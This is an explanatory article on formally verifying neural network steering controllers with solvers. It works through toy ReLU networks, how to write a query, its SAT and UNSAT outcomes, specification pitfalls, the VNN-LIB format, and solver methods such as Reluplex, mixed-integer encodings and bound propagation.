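# Formal verification of neural networks that steer vehicles: asking a solver whether the network can ever turn the wrong way

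## Steering by neural network and the question put to a solver

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof instead of testing to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. Steering is one of its most studied applications. Researchers have trained networks that issue turn advisories to unmanned aircraft and networks that drive a small robot across a room to a target. Before such a vehicle moves, they want to know whether the network could ever turn it the wrong way. Proof is possible here because a trained network is a fixed formula, built from additions, multiplications and one simple non-linear step. A program called a solver can check that formula over a whole range of inputs at once.

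### What goes in and what comes out

A neural controller is a neural network that outputs a steering command or a choice among manoeuvres. On a planned route, it has to bring the vehicle to the next waypoint (the next point on the route to head for) without a collision. These two aims can conflict. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller trained to avoid other aircraft while straying as little as possible from its goal. For such a controller, turning away from the goal is sometimes correct.

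The inputs are numbers that describe the situation at one moment. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies a small robot that carries no map and is controlled by a network with nine inputs. Seven are lidar readings, which are distances measured by laser, up to one metre, in directions 30° apart across the half-circle in front of the robot. The other two are the angle and the distance to the target. The network has three outputs, one each for moving forward, turning left and turning right.

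*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the position, heading and speed of another aircraft and score five advisories, from a strong left turn to a strong right one. The system issues the advisory with the best score. Other controllers output a turn rate directly. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) reports on a network that navigates by vision, so its input is a camera image rather than separate measurements.

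Training adjusts the internal numbers of such a network, either to match recorded correct outputs or to earn a high reward. No engineer writes in the rule "turn towards the waypoint". In the robot study, the robot's reward at each step increased with how much closer it got to the target, minus a small fixed penalty for the time spent. Reaching the target added one point, and a collision subtracted one. Sensible steering earns a high reward under this scheme, but the scheme does not forbid a left turn when the target is on the right. Whether the trained network ever makes such a turn depends on its final internal numbers.

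### Layers, weights and the ReLU

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. In the networks discussed here, the unit then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, x), to the sum. The unit is "active" if the sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and "inactive" if the sum is negative and becomes zero. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b therefore turns the vector v into ReLU(Wv + b). The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. The robot's controller has two ReLU layers of 16 units each between its inputs and its outputs.

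A toy controller with one input shows what follows from this. Let x be the bearing of the waypoint in degrees to the right of the vehicle's nose, between 0 and 90, and let the output be a turn rate in degrees per second, positive for right and negative for left:

turn rate = 0.1·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 42) + 8·ReLU(x − 44) − 4·ReLU(x − 46)

The weights are hand-picked to contain a fault; no training produced them. As x grows, the four units become active one after another, and each time the formula changes:

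| Bearing x | Active units | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 42 | first | 0.1x |
| 42 to 44 | first and second | 168 − 3.9x |
| 44 to 46 | first, second and third | 4.1x − 184 |
| 46 to 90 | all four | 0.1x |

The output is a chain of straight segments joined end to end. Every ReLU network has this structure. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, define a linear region as the set of inputs that activate the same units. Within one region, the network computes a single linear formula (strictly, an affine one, since it includes a constant). Neighbouring formulas agree at the border, so the output never jumps. Mathematicians call such a function continuous and piecewise linear.

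With two inputs, the regions are polygons. A first layer of three units draws three lines across the plane, which cut it into at most seven pieces, one fewer than the eight on-off combinations of three units. Later layers cut these pieces again. In the input space, these later cuts are straight inside each existing piece and change direction where they cross into the next. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, therefore follow earlier work in calling them "bent hyperplanes". The same structure holds for networks that process images, because convolutional and residual layers are also linear mappings, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) points out. The structure does not hold for networks built on smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which need other methods.

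A controller that picks among manoeuvres also has a decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's chosen action changes, for instance where the scores for "left" and "right" tie. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) distinguishes this boundary from the borders of the linear regions. Inside one region both scores are linear, so their difference is linear, and the inputs where it equals zero form a flat piece, which is a point if the network has one input, a line segment if it has two, and a patch of a plane if it has three. The full decision boundary consists of these pieces joined at the region borders. In the toy controller, the action changes from "right" to "left" at about 43.1° and back to "right" at about 44.9°.

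The scores change gradually across a decision boundary, but the chosen action changes abruptly. A network with separate outputs for strong left and strong right can switch from one to the other after an arbitrarily small change in a sensor reading.

### What testing leaves open

Suppose an engineer tests the toy controller at 10° intervals. The vehicle turns right at 4.0° per second at 40° and at 5.0° per second at 50°, and all ten results lie on one straight line through zero. The engineer could not tell from these results that at 44° the vehicle turns left at 3.6° per second.

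A finer grid would catch this particular fault, since there is only one input to vary. The robot's controller has nine inputs, so testing ten values for each takes a billion combinations, and neighbouring lidar values would still be about eleven centimetres apart. Engineers ran 1.5 million simulated encounters for an earlier version of the ACAS Xu logic, but Katz and colleagues judge that number insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faults between the samples. The architecture does not rule out such faults either. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) restates a known result that a ReLU network with enough parameters can represent any continuous piecewise linear function, including one with a narrow spike in the wrong direction. Good test results are still evidence about situations like the ones tested, but they do not establish how the network behaves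 in every situation in a range.

Piecewise linearity makes an exhaustive check possible in principle. A linear formula on a bounded region with flat sides takes its highest and lowest values at the corners, so checking the corners is enough to cover the whole region. Evaluating the toy controller at 0, 42, 44, 46 and 90 degrees gives the exact range of its output over all bearings. But a network can have too many regions to check one by one. Huchette and colleagues describe a single-input network with four units per layer in which each extra layer multiplies the number of segments by four, so ten layers give more than a million. Trained networks may have far fewer, but Gaines and Bi still say that calculating the regions exactly is intractable for most networks. A useful solver therefore has to check large groups of regions together.

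### The question and its possible answers

The question for the solver is whether any input in a given range makes the network do something it should not. For a vehicle following a route, the question might be whether the network ever commands a sharp left turn when the waypoint lies to the right and the way is clear.

The property to be verified is that, for every input in the range, the network does not turn sharply left when the waypoint is on the right and the way is clear. The solver receives the negation of this property, called the query. Amir and colleagues describe the usual query as two conditions, one that limits the inputs to the situations of interest and one that describes the unwanted output. The solver searches for an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second.

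- SAT, short for "satisfiable": a violating input exists, and the solver returns one. This input is the counterexample.
- UNSAT, "unsatisfiable": no violating input exists anywhere in the range, so the property holds there.
- No answer: the solver runs out of time or memory, or stops with "unknown".

The names confuse newcomers because SAT sounds like approval but means that the controller can violate the property. For example, we can ask whether any bearing between 10° and 90° makes the toy network turn left at 3° per second or faster. The answer is SAT, and a possible counterexample is 44°, which anyone can check by putting 44 into the formula. The counterexample proves the property false, but it doesn't show how often the fault would occur in use. Here the violating bearings fill a band only about 0.3° wide.

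When the same question is restricted to bearings between 50° and 90°, the solver returns UNSAT. All four units are active throughout this range, so the formula is 0.1x and the turn rate never falls below 5° per second to the right. This result is stronger than any number of passed tests because it covers all of the infinitely many bearings in the range. It does not cover 44°, which lies outside the range, and its value depends on the range and threshold that someone wrote into the query.

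The third outcome, a timeout or an "unknown", leaves the question open, because a solver that has searched for an hour without finding a violation has not shown that there is none. The field's main contest awards ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and zero for a timeout or an "unknown" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

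### One decision or a whole journey

All of these questions are open-loop, meaning that they concern the network alone and a single output. A closed-loop question concerns the network together with the vehicle it moves, for example whether the vehicle reaches the waypoint from every starting position in some set. The two kinds of question can have different answers. Suppose the toy controller steers a vehicle that turns on the spot, and the waypoint is 44° to its right. The first command is a left turn at 3.6° per second, which violates the open-loop property. If the controller issues one command per second, the waypoint is 47.6° to the right a second later, every later command is a right turn, and the vehicle eventually faces the waypoint. If it issues ten commands per second, the bearing rises to about 44.9°, the commanded turn rate falls to zero, and the vehicle never faces the waypoint.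 The open-loop counterexample is the same in both cases, so only an analysis of the motion can distinguish them. A network that satisfies an open-loop property can also fail to reach the waypoint, since a robot can alternate forever between left and right turns that each look reasonable in isolation. Amir and colleagues note that closed-loop questions are harder because each output changes the next input. They are also harder because the analysis has to include the vehicle's equations of motion.

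### From small networks to yearly competitions

Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, count papers by Pulina and Tacchella, the first from 2010, among the earliest on verifying neural networks. Those papers replaced the network's non-linear function with a series of constant steps and passed the result to an existing general-purpose checker. The method could handle at most 20 hidden units. Other early attempts used SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. These solvers were built for other purposes, mostly lacked direct support for the ReLU, and could not handle networks of practical size.

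Solvers built for neural networks changed this from 2017. Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, with rules that handle the ReLU directly. They tested it on the ACAS Xu prototype networks, each with 300 ReLU units. In the same year, Ehlers published Planet, which combined a logical solver with linear approximations of the ReLU.

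Competitions followed as the number of tools grew. A contest for closed-loop problems began in 2019, and VNN-COMP, which covers open-loop problems, began in 2020. VNN-COMP has taken place every year since, most recently in July 2026. Its organisers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost and supply the networks and queries in shared file formats, so that many solvers can be tested on the same queries. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks.

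## Writing "never turn the wrong way" as a precise query

Before a solver can check a requirement, somebody has to translate it from ordinary language into numerical inequalities. For "never turn the wrong way", they have to decide how far to one side the waypoint must lie, how hard a turn must be to count, and whether an obstacle would excuse it.

### An example network and its query

Take a controller with two inputs. The bearing x is the direction of the waypoint as a fraction of a half-turn, positive to the right, so 0 is straight ahead, 0.5 is 90° to the right and 1 is directly behind. The distance d runs from 0, at the waypoint, to 1, the greatest distance the designers expect. The output u is a turn command, positive for right:

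u = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + d − 1.2)

The weights are again hand-picked. If x is 0.5 and d is 0.4, then x + d − 1.2 is −0.3, the second ReLU outputs zero, and u is 0.5, which is a right turn towards the waypoint.

The requirement is that the vehicle never turns sharply left while the waypoint is clearly on its right. Suppose the engineers agree that "clearly on the right" means a bearing of 36° or more, that the requirement should hold at every distance, and that any command of −0.5 or below is a sharp left. The property is then:

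for all x and d: if 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 1, then u > −0.5

A statement of the form "whenever A holds, B holds" is false exactly when there is a case with A and without B. Negating the property therefore leaves the input region alone and reverses only the output condition. The query is:

are there an x and a d with 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 and u ≤ −0.5?

The solver also needs the network expressed as constraints. *Incorrect by Construction* (Papusha, Wu and colleagues, 2020) does this by introducing a variable for each intermediate result. Here two are enough, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x + d − 1.2), with u = p − 3q. Each ReLU becomes a pair of rules. For q, these are q = 0 if x + d − 1.2 is negative, and q = x + d − 1.2 otherwise. A counterexample is any choice of values that satisfies these rules and the five inequalities of the query. Software can generate the rules for larger networks.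 *Lantern*, a package from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, does this for certain networks built in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and passes the rules to the SMT solver Z3.

Some requirements set both a lower and an upper limit on the output. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from cruise control. The network takes the car's own speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the distance between the cars (0 to 150), and its suggested acceleration y should stay between −3 and 1. The negated condition, which describes a violation, is "y < −3 or y > 1". The solver can treat the two halves as separate queries, and the property holds only if both are UNSAT.

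### When the network scores several manoeuvres

Many controllers have no single turn command to compare with −0.5. Suppose a network scores strong left, weak left, straight on, weak right and strong right as s₁ to s₅, and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre with the highest score. "Strong left is never chosen" then becomes a comparison of scores. The input region stays as before, and the output condition of the query is:

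s₁ ≥ s₂ and s₁ ≥ s₃ and s₁ ≥ s₄ and s₁ ≥ s₅

UNSAT means that at every input in the region, some other manoeuvre scores higher than strong left, though not necessarily the same one at each input.

A requirement that the network always choose strong right needs a different query. It is violated if any other option scores at least as high as strong right, so the comparisons are joined by "or": s₁ ≥ s₅ or s₂ ≥ s₅ or s₃ ≥ s₅ or s₄ ≥ s₅. The ten ACAS Xu properties include requirements of both kinds. As Katz and colleagues point out, the option with the lowest score is selected in those networks, so every comparison must be reversed. Otherwise, a query meant to check whether strong left is ever selected would check whether it is ever the worst option.

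The query needs a rule for tied scores. Papusha and colleagues define the chosen class as the one whose score is strictly greater than all the others, so an input with a tie for the highest score belongs to no class. Ties usually occur only on the thin surface of the decision boundary, but they can fill whole regions. For instance, the digit-recognition network in the same paper ends with a ReLU, so several scores can be exactly zero over a range of inputs. If a steering network had this structure and its software settled ties by choosing the first manoeuvre on the list, say a sharp left, the vehicle could make that turn throughout such a region even though the strict query returned UNSAT.

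The query should therefore break ties the same way the software does. If the software picks the first tied manoeuvre on its list, strong left wins all its ties, so every comparison for it uses ≥. Weak left loses ties only to strong left, so it needs s₂ > s₁ but only s₂ ≥ s₃, s₂ ≥ s₄ and s₂ ≥ s₅. If the rule is unknown, using ≥ everywhere is the cautious option. It may produce a counterexample in which the real software would break the tie safely, but it cannot miss a case where the software would choose strong left.

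Even with the right rule, rounding can change the solver's answer close to a tie or a threshold. Ladner and colleagues note that relaxing a query's constraints by a small tolerance, as earlier competitions did to allow for rounding, can turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one. Adding a margin to the query makes the proof less sensitive to rounding and tolerances. If the engineer asks whether s₁ + 0.01 can be at least as high as every other score, UNSAT means that for every input the query covers, some other manoeuvre scores more than 0.01 above s₁.

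### Local robustness and wide regions

The properties so far state what the vehicle should do over a wide range of situations. Local robustness instead requires only that small changes to an input don't change the network's decision. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input if it chooses the same action at every input that differs by at most δ in each coordinate. The query restricts inputs to this small box around the original and requires the network to choose a different action.

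"The same action" has no obvious meaning for a network with numeric outputs, so Bukhari and colleagues require each output to stay within a fixed distance of its original value. Their network locates the centre of the track in a camera image. The example network passes such a check at x = 0.5 and d = 0.4. If each input changes by at most 0.05, x + d is at most 1.0, so the second ReLU stays at zero and u = x. The command therefore changes by at most 0.05.

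A network can pass a local robustness check and still give the wrong command. The check compares the network's output at one input with its outputs at nearby inputs, and it ignores where the waypoint is. A controller that always turned sharply left would pass everywhere because its decision never changes. Each check also covers only a small part of the steering query's region. The box just used has sides of 0.1, and it takes 80 such boxes to fill that region.

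An engineer also cannot require local robustness at every input, because it fails next to any decision boundary. Katz and colleagues define a global version that avoids this problem by comparing scores. It requires that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each score differs by at most ε. To check this, the solver has to handle two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it can't confine the search to a small box. Katz and colleagues could prove this property only on small networks.

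Local robustness remains common because it is easy to write: it requires only an example input and one or two numbers. Bukhari and colleagues observe that meaningful wide regions are hard to specify except in simple problems with few inputs, so engineers usually check points from their existing data, which gives no real guarantee for unseen data. A network whose inputs are a bearing and a distance has few enough inputs for a wide region, and "sharply left with the waypoint on the right" is meaningful at every point in that region.

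### A waypoint directly behind

The example's region extends to x = 1, where the waypoint is directly behind the vehicle and some reasonable-sounding requirements become impossible to meet. Suppose the engineers require firm turns towards the waypoint, with u ≥ 0.3 whenever it lies 36° or more to the right and u ≤ −0.3 whenever it lies 36° or more to the left. A waypoint directly behind is both 180° to the right and 180° to the left, so both conditions apply and no command can satisfy them.

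Leaving out that one direction does not help if the command varies continuously as the waypoint moves round the vehicle. If such a controller turns right for a waypoint at 90° to the right and left for one at 90° to the left, its command goes from positive to negative as the waypoint moves from the right side to the left by way of the back. By the intermediate value theorem, the command is zero at some bearing along the way, so the vehicle does not turn there even though the waypoint is behind it. A controller that is continuous at every bearing therefore cannot always turn firmly towards the waypoint.

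It can always avoid turning sharply away, however. For waypoints on the right, the formula

u = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises to 0.5 at 90° and falls back to zero directly behind. With the mirror image for waypoints on the left, the command is continuous all the way round and never points away from the waypoint. This is why the example query looks for a sharp left, and does not treat every failure to turn right as a violation. One awkwardness remains. If the engineers add the mirror-image property for the left side, a continuous controller facing a waypoint directly behind may turn sharply in neither direction, although a sharp turn either way would be sensible. Ending both regions a little earlier, at 171° for example, removes that restriction.

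The continuity argument need not apply to a network that receives the bearing as a plain number. As the waypoint passes behind the vehicle, x jumps from 1 to −1, and the network can output a firm right at 1 and a firm left at −1 without any steep slope in between. However, this makes the network sensitive to sensor noise. If the waypoint is 179.5° to the right and the sensor error is up to one degree, the measured bearing can switch between far right and far left from one moment to the next. The commands may then cancel out, leaving the vehicle facing away from the waypoint.

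*Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) demonstrates this kind of failure in a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to move a point around a circle of radius 1 to a target. With noise of magnitude 0.1 added to the measured position, a run that began near the point opposite the target got stuck close to its start. The position there is a pair of coordinates, which has no cut, so changing how the angle is written probably wouldn't fix the problem by itself. With hysteresis, the controller keeps turning the way it began until the bearing is well past the switching point. Its command then depends on the remembered direction as well as the bearing, so the argument from continuity no longer applies, and the query must include the remembered direction as an input.

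The cut also affects how engineers write local robustness properties. A box of radius 0.02 around x = 0.99 should include the bearings just across the cut, from −1 to −0.99, but the interval from 0.97 to 1.01 omits them. The input condition must be "0.97 ≤ x ≤ 1 or −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.99". Without the second range, a solver could certify the controller as robust even where a tiny error reverses its turn.

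### How a query can differ from the requirement

That missing interval is a specification error, meaning that the solver correctly answers the wrong query. Some of these errors produce false alarms and others produce false assurance. False assurance is harder to notice because UNSAT comes with no example to inspect, while an engineer can look at a false alarm's counterexample and recognise it as absurd.

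False alarms often come from regions that contain impossible states. To avoid the cut, an engineer may replace the bearing by its sine and cosine and let each range from −1 to 1. That box includes the pair (0, 0), which is not the sine and cosine of any angle. The cruise-control region above has a similar corner, where the car stands still while the gap to the car ahead closes at a speed of 50. This requires the car ahead to be reversing at 50, so a violation found only there may not matter on a motorway. Adding constraints that link the inputs shrinks the region to states that can occur. If the solver returns UNSAT for the oversized region, the engineer can leave it as it is, since the proof covers the real states too.

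Deciding which waypoints a vehicle can reach can take some work. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues model a ground vehicle that has to be at a given location with a given heading and speed, and formally define which waypoints are feasible for it. Without such a condition, a query could count a missed waypoint as a controller error even when no controller could have reached it.

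A region that omits real states gives false assurance. The example region leaves out bearings below 36° and distances beyond d = 1, so an UNSAT answer would not cover a vehicle that had strayed further from its route than the designers expected. Using the wrong units can also exclude real states. If someone writes the limits in degrees, 36 ≤ x ≤ 180, for a network that expects fractions of a half-turn, the solver will search a region that contains no real bearing.

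A query can also be UNSAT for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. A sign error can produce the region 0.2 ≤ x ≤ −0.2, which is empty. If the network's last step limits u to between −1 and 1, no input can produce a command of −30. A script that generates the score comparisons may compare a manoeuvre with itself and add s₁ > s₁, which no number satisfies. In all these cases the solver would "prove" the property for any network. Two quick checks catch most such mistakes. The first is to run the query without its output condition, which should give SAT. The second is to run the full query on a network with a known fault.

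Published descriptions also differ on whether the output condition describes safe or unsafe behaviour. Demarchi and colleagues describe it as the safe zone, whereas VNN-COMP treats the whole specification as the definition of a counterexample. If the limits −3 ≤ y ≤ 1 were copied unchanged into the competition's format, they would define acceptable behaviour as the violation, and the solver would return SAT as soon as it found one normal acceleration. The range in the same example is also inconsistent, given as −3 to 1 in the formula but −1 to 3 in the sentence explaining it. A solver would check the range in the formula, even if the designers meant the other one.

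A syntax check cannot show whether a query handles obstacles correctly. The two-input example network has no information about obstacles, so a sharp turn away from the target is never justified. For the small robot that Amir and colleagues studied, such a turn is justified if the lidar shows a wall between the robot and the target. Engineers writing a query about that robot's wrong turns therefore have to choose minimum lidar readings for the input region. If the minimum is too low, the solver will report justified swerves as faults, and if it is too high, the proof will cover only open floor. The minimum readings would also ensure clear space only along the seven lidar beams, which are about half a metre apart at their full range of one metre.

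Sometimes a counterexample shows that the requirement was too strict. Katz and colleagues found that one ACAS Xu property was false for 35 networks, but later judged the behaviour acceptable because those networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.

### VNN-LIB, the shared format for queries

The competition's solvers read their queries in a format called VNN-LIB. The network is a separate file in ONNX, a widely used format for trained models, and the VNN-LIB file contains the conditions on its inputs and outputs. After an opening line with the version number, the steering query in version 2.0 looks like this:

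```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output U real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= U[0] -0.5))
```

X[0] is the bearing, X[1] the distance and U[0] the turn command. The solver looks for values that make all five assertions true together.

Version 1.0 could also express this query, with fixed variable names and no declarations. However, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), it assumed one network with one input array and one output array. It also had no formal grammar, so solvers came to accept incompatible variants, and it didn't precisely define what a query meant. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025.

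For steering, the most useful addition is probably that one query can refer to several networks, or to the same network several times. Suppose that moving the waypoint to the mirror-image bearing should reverse the controller's command. Checking this takes two copies of the network, with inputs (x, d) and (−x, d), and a query for inputs at which the two commands fail to cancel to within, say, 0.1. In version 2.0, the user declares the second copy "equal-to" the first. The global robustness property of Katz and colleagues also needs two copies of one network. To compare a controller with a retrained or compressed version of itself, the user declares the second network "isomorphic-to" the first, which means that it has the same structure but possibly different weights. A query could then look for inputs where the original turns right and the compressed version turns left.

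Under version 1.0, engineers handled such cases by first merging the copies into one large network. Roy and colleagues object that the solver cannot apply what it has derived about one copy to the other, and that the merged file is not the one that runs on the vehicle.

Version 2.0 also accepts networks with several inputs, such as a camera image and other measurements, and lets a query constrain values inside the hidden layers. A query must also state the type of number. Types such as float32 refer to the rounded arithmetic that computers use, while "real", as in the query above, explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding, though the result may then fail on the actual machine.

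Published accounts disagree about what arithmetic version 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues write that it had the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, but Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. The missing grammar may explain this, since what counted as valid depended on the tool. Steering queries need arithmetic for any constraint that links inputs, such as one that rules out a reversing car. Requiring the squares of an angle's sine and cosine to add up to one also needs multiplication of variables. Version 2.0 has a notation for this, but individual solvers may not support it.

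At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 specification. The tools could read most of these and fell back on version 1.0 when a specification used an unsupported construct.

Both versions are limited to questions about whether some input exists. "At every bearing there is some distance at which the vehicle turns right" does not fit this form, because a violation would be a bearing at which the vehicle fails to turn right at every distance, and the assertions cannot express "every".

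## How a solver finds a wrong turn or proves there is none

The steering query from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. The controller computes u = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + d − 1.2), where x is the waypoint's bearing and d is its distance. A violation is a sharp left turn (u ≤ −0.5) when the waypoint is on the right (x from 0.2 to 1, d from 0 to 1). This query is enough to compare solvers, which differ mainly in how they handle the two possible states of each ReLU.

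### Solving the example by cases

The first ReLU is active throughout the region because x is never below 0.2, so ReLU(x) equals x. The second can be active or inactive.

If it is inactive, u = x. The command is then at least 0.2, which is a right turn, so this case contains no violation.

If the ReLU is active, u = x − 3(x + d − 1.2) = 3.6 − 2x − 3d. At x = 0.8 and d = 0.9, this is −0.7. The solver returns SAT, and the counterexample is a waypoint 144° to the right at 90% of the maximum distance.

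The formula for the active case also shows where the other violations lie. They fill the corner where 2x + 3d is at least 4.1, which is about 8% of the region's area, and the worst is u = −1.4 at x = 1 and d = 1. All of them have a distance of at least 0.7, so suppose the engineers limit the controller to waypoints with d ≤ 0.6 and repeat the query. In the inactive case u is still at least 0.2, and in the active case its lowest value is −0.2, at x = 1 and d = 0.6. No input brings u down to −0.5, so the answer is now UNSAT.

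### An "or" for every ReLU

An SMT solver can follow the same reasoning if each ReLU is written as a choice. With z = x + d − 1.2 for the number that enters the second ReLU and q for the number that leaves it, the rule is:

(z ≥ 0 and q = z) or (z < 0 and q = 0)

One component of the solver picks one side of every "or". Another checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a common solution. If they have none, the first component tries a different combination of sides.

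A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues report that solvers run into this growth in practice too. Much of their effort goes into choices that don't affect the answer, because many units can be in only one state over the region of the query, like the first ReLU in the example, and others hardly influence the output in question.

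### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex postpones the choices. It gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output (z and q in the example), and at first treats them as unrelated.

The simplex method, on which Reluplex builds, keeps a current value for every variable such that all the linear equations are true. It repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its permitted range and moves it back, changing other variables to compensate. Reluplex adds a repair step for ReLUs. When q differs from max(0, z), it changes one to match the other. A repair may push another variable out of range, which a later step corrects. If all the ranges and ReLU rules hold, the current values are a counterexample. If a variable is out of range and no other variable has room to compensate, the constraints have no solution.

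One possible run on the original query, with d up to 1, starts at x = 0.2 and d = 0, which gives z = −1, q = 0 and u = 0.2. The query requires u ≤ −0.5, and since u = x − 3q, Reluplex raises q to 0.233. Every linear constraint now holds, but q should be zero when z is −1. Reluplex therefore raises z to 0.233 to match q. This requires a larger x + d, so d goes up to its limit of 1 and x to 0.433. The larger x forces q up again to keep u at −0.5, and q no longer equals z. Further repairs move x to 0.511, 0.537, 0.546 and 0.549, approaching 0.55 without ever reaching it.

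To end such loops, Katz and colleagues' implementation counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold they chose by experiment. In the active case, q = z is an ordinary linear equation, and simplex directly finds x = 0.55 and d = 1, where u is exactly −0.5. Often no split is necessary. In Katz and colleagues' worked example, which uses a network with two hidden units, the repairs alone lead to a solution.

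Reluplex also tightens the ranges of its variables as it searches. Once it shows that a ReLU's input must be positive, it can treat that unit as active and doesn't need to split on it. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest this way.

When a range becomes empty (its lower end has risen above its upper end), the current combination of choices is impossible. The contradiction may come from a split earlier than the latest one. Katz and colleagues describe a search eight splits deep in which the fifth split caused the contradiction. Reluplex can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once. *NeuralSAT*, a solver from George Mason University that competed in VNN-COMP 2026, also learns rules from contradictions through conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from general logic solvers. Suppose a contradiction arises because unit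 12 is active and unit 40 is inactive, whatever the other units do. The solver records a new rule that these two choices cannot occur together, then skips every combination that contains both. According to the developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, NeuralSAT combines this learning with bounds on the network that show when a set of choices is infeasible.

### A yes-or-no variable for every ReLU

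Engineers had another ready-made tool in mixed-integer programming, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, write each ReLU with one extra variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

- q ≥ z
- q ≤ z + Mδ
- q ≥ 0
- q ≤ M(1 − δ)

M is a large constant. When δ = 0, the first two lines force q = z and the third makes z non-negative, so the unit is active. When δ = 1, the last two lines force q = 0 and the first makes z zero or negative, so the unit is inactive. The remaining lines impose no real restriction if M is large enough.

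M must be large enough for the solver's answer to be correct. In the original query, z lies between −1 and 0.8, so M = 1 is sufficient. With M = 0.5, the constraints would exclude every input for which z is above 0.5. A query for commands of −1 or below would then return UNSAT, although the controller outputs −1.4 at x = 1 and d = 1. A very large M keeps the answer correct but slows the solver. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program and gives a first bound on u. With M = 100 and d ≤ 0.6, that bound is about −150, which is too loose to be useful, so the solver has to start fixing the δ variables to 0 or 1.

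Lomuscio and Maganti call their method linear programming, although the δ variables make it mixed-integer. They tested it on a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The network has four inputs (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn), three layers of 16 ReLUs, and two outputs that score pushing left and pushing right. The track ends 2.4 units either side of the centre. When the cart is at least 2 units left of the centre and the pole is nearly upright, the controller should push right, and the property required the score for pushing right to be at least ten higher than the score for pushing left.

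For a narrow range of speeds and angles, the solver found no violation. For a wider range, it returned a counterexample in which the cart is 2.0 units left of centre and still moving left at 0.4, with the pole leaning very slightly to the right. The cart's position and the pole's lean both call for a push to the right, but Lomuscio and Maganti report that the controller pushes left. The query alone would not establish this, because it also accepts states in which the push to the right scores higher by less than ten points. The solver took less than a second. This is one of the earliest cases in which a solver found a neural controller acting in the wrong direction.

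Harder queries took longer to solve. For a network that swings a two-link arm, a query with 173 yes-or-no variables took 3.3 seconds and one with 192 took 47 seconds, though the queries also differed in other ways. Lomuscio and Maganti judged their formula faster to solve than the mixed-integer version that Katz and colleagues had used for comparison, but they could not test this directly because they had no access to the same networks.

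### Bounds in place of cases

Bound propagation avoids the search by passing a range of inputs through the network and computing a range guaranteed to contain every resulting output. If every value in this output range is acceptable, the property holds.

The simplest form is interval arithmetic. For the query with d ≤ 0.6, x lies between 0.2 and 1, so z = x + d − 1.2 lies between −1 and 0.4, and q lies between 0 and 0.4. The command u = x − 3q is therefore at least 0.2 − 3 × 0.4 = −1. This bound is below −0.5, so the result is inconclusive, even though the true minimum is −0.2.

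The bound is loose because it combines x = 0.2 in the first term with x = 1 in the second. Wang, Pei and colleagues, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem and illustrate it with a toy network that outputs a steering angle. Its inputs are the distance r to an intruder, from 4 to 6, and the angle of approach a, from 1 to 5. One hidden unit computes 2r + 3a, another computes r + a, and the output is their difference. Interval arithmetic puts the steering angle between 0 and 22, so it cannot confirm that the angle stays within a required maximum of 20. Their tool, ReluVal, keeps the formulas and subtracts them to get r + 2a, which narrows the range to 6 to 16. If a unit might be either active or inactive, however, one formula is no longer enough, and ReluVal may have to use plain numbers instead.

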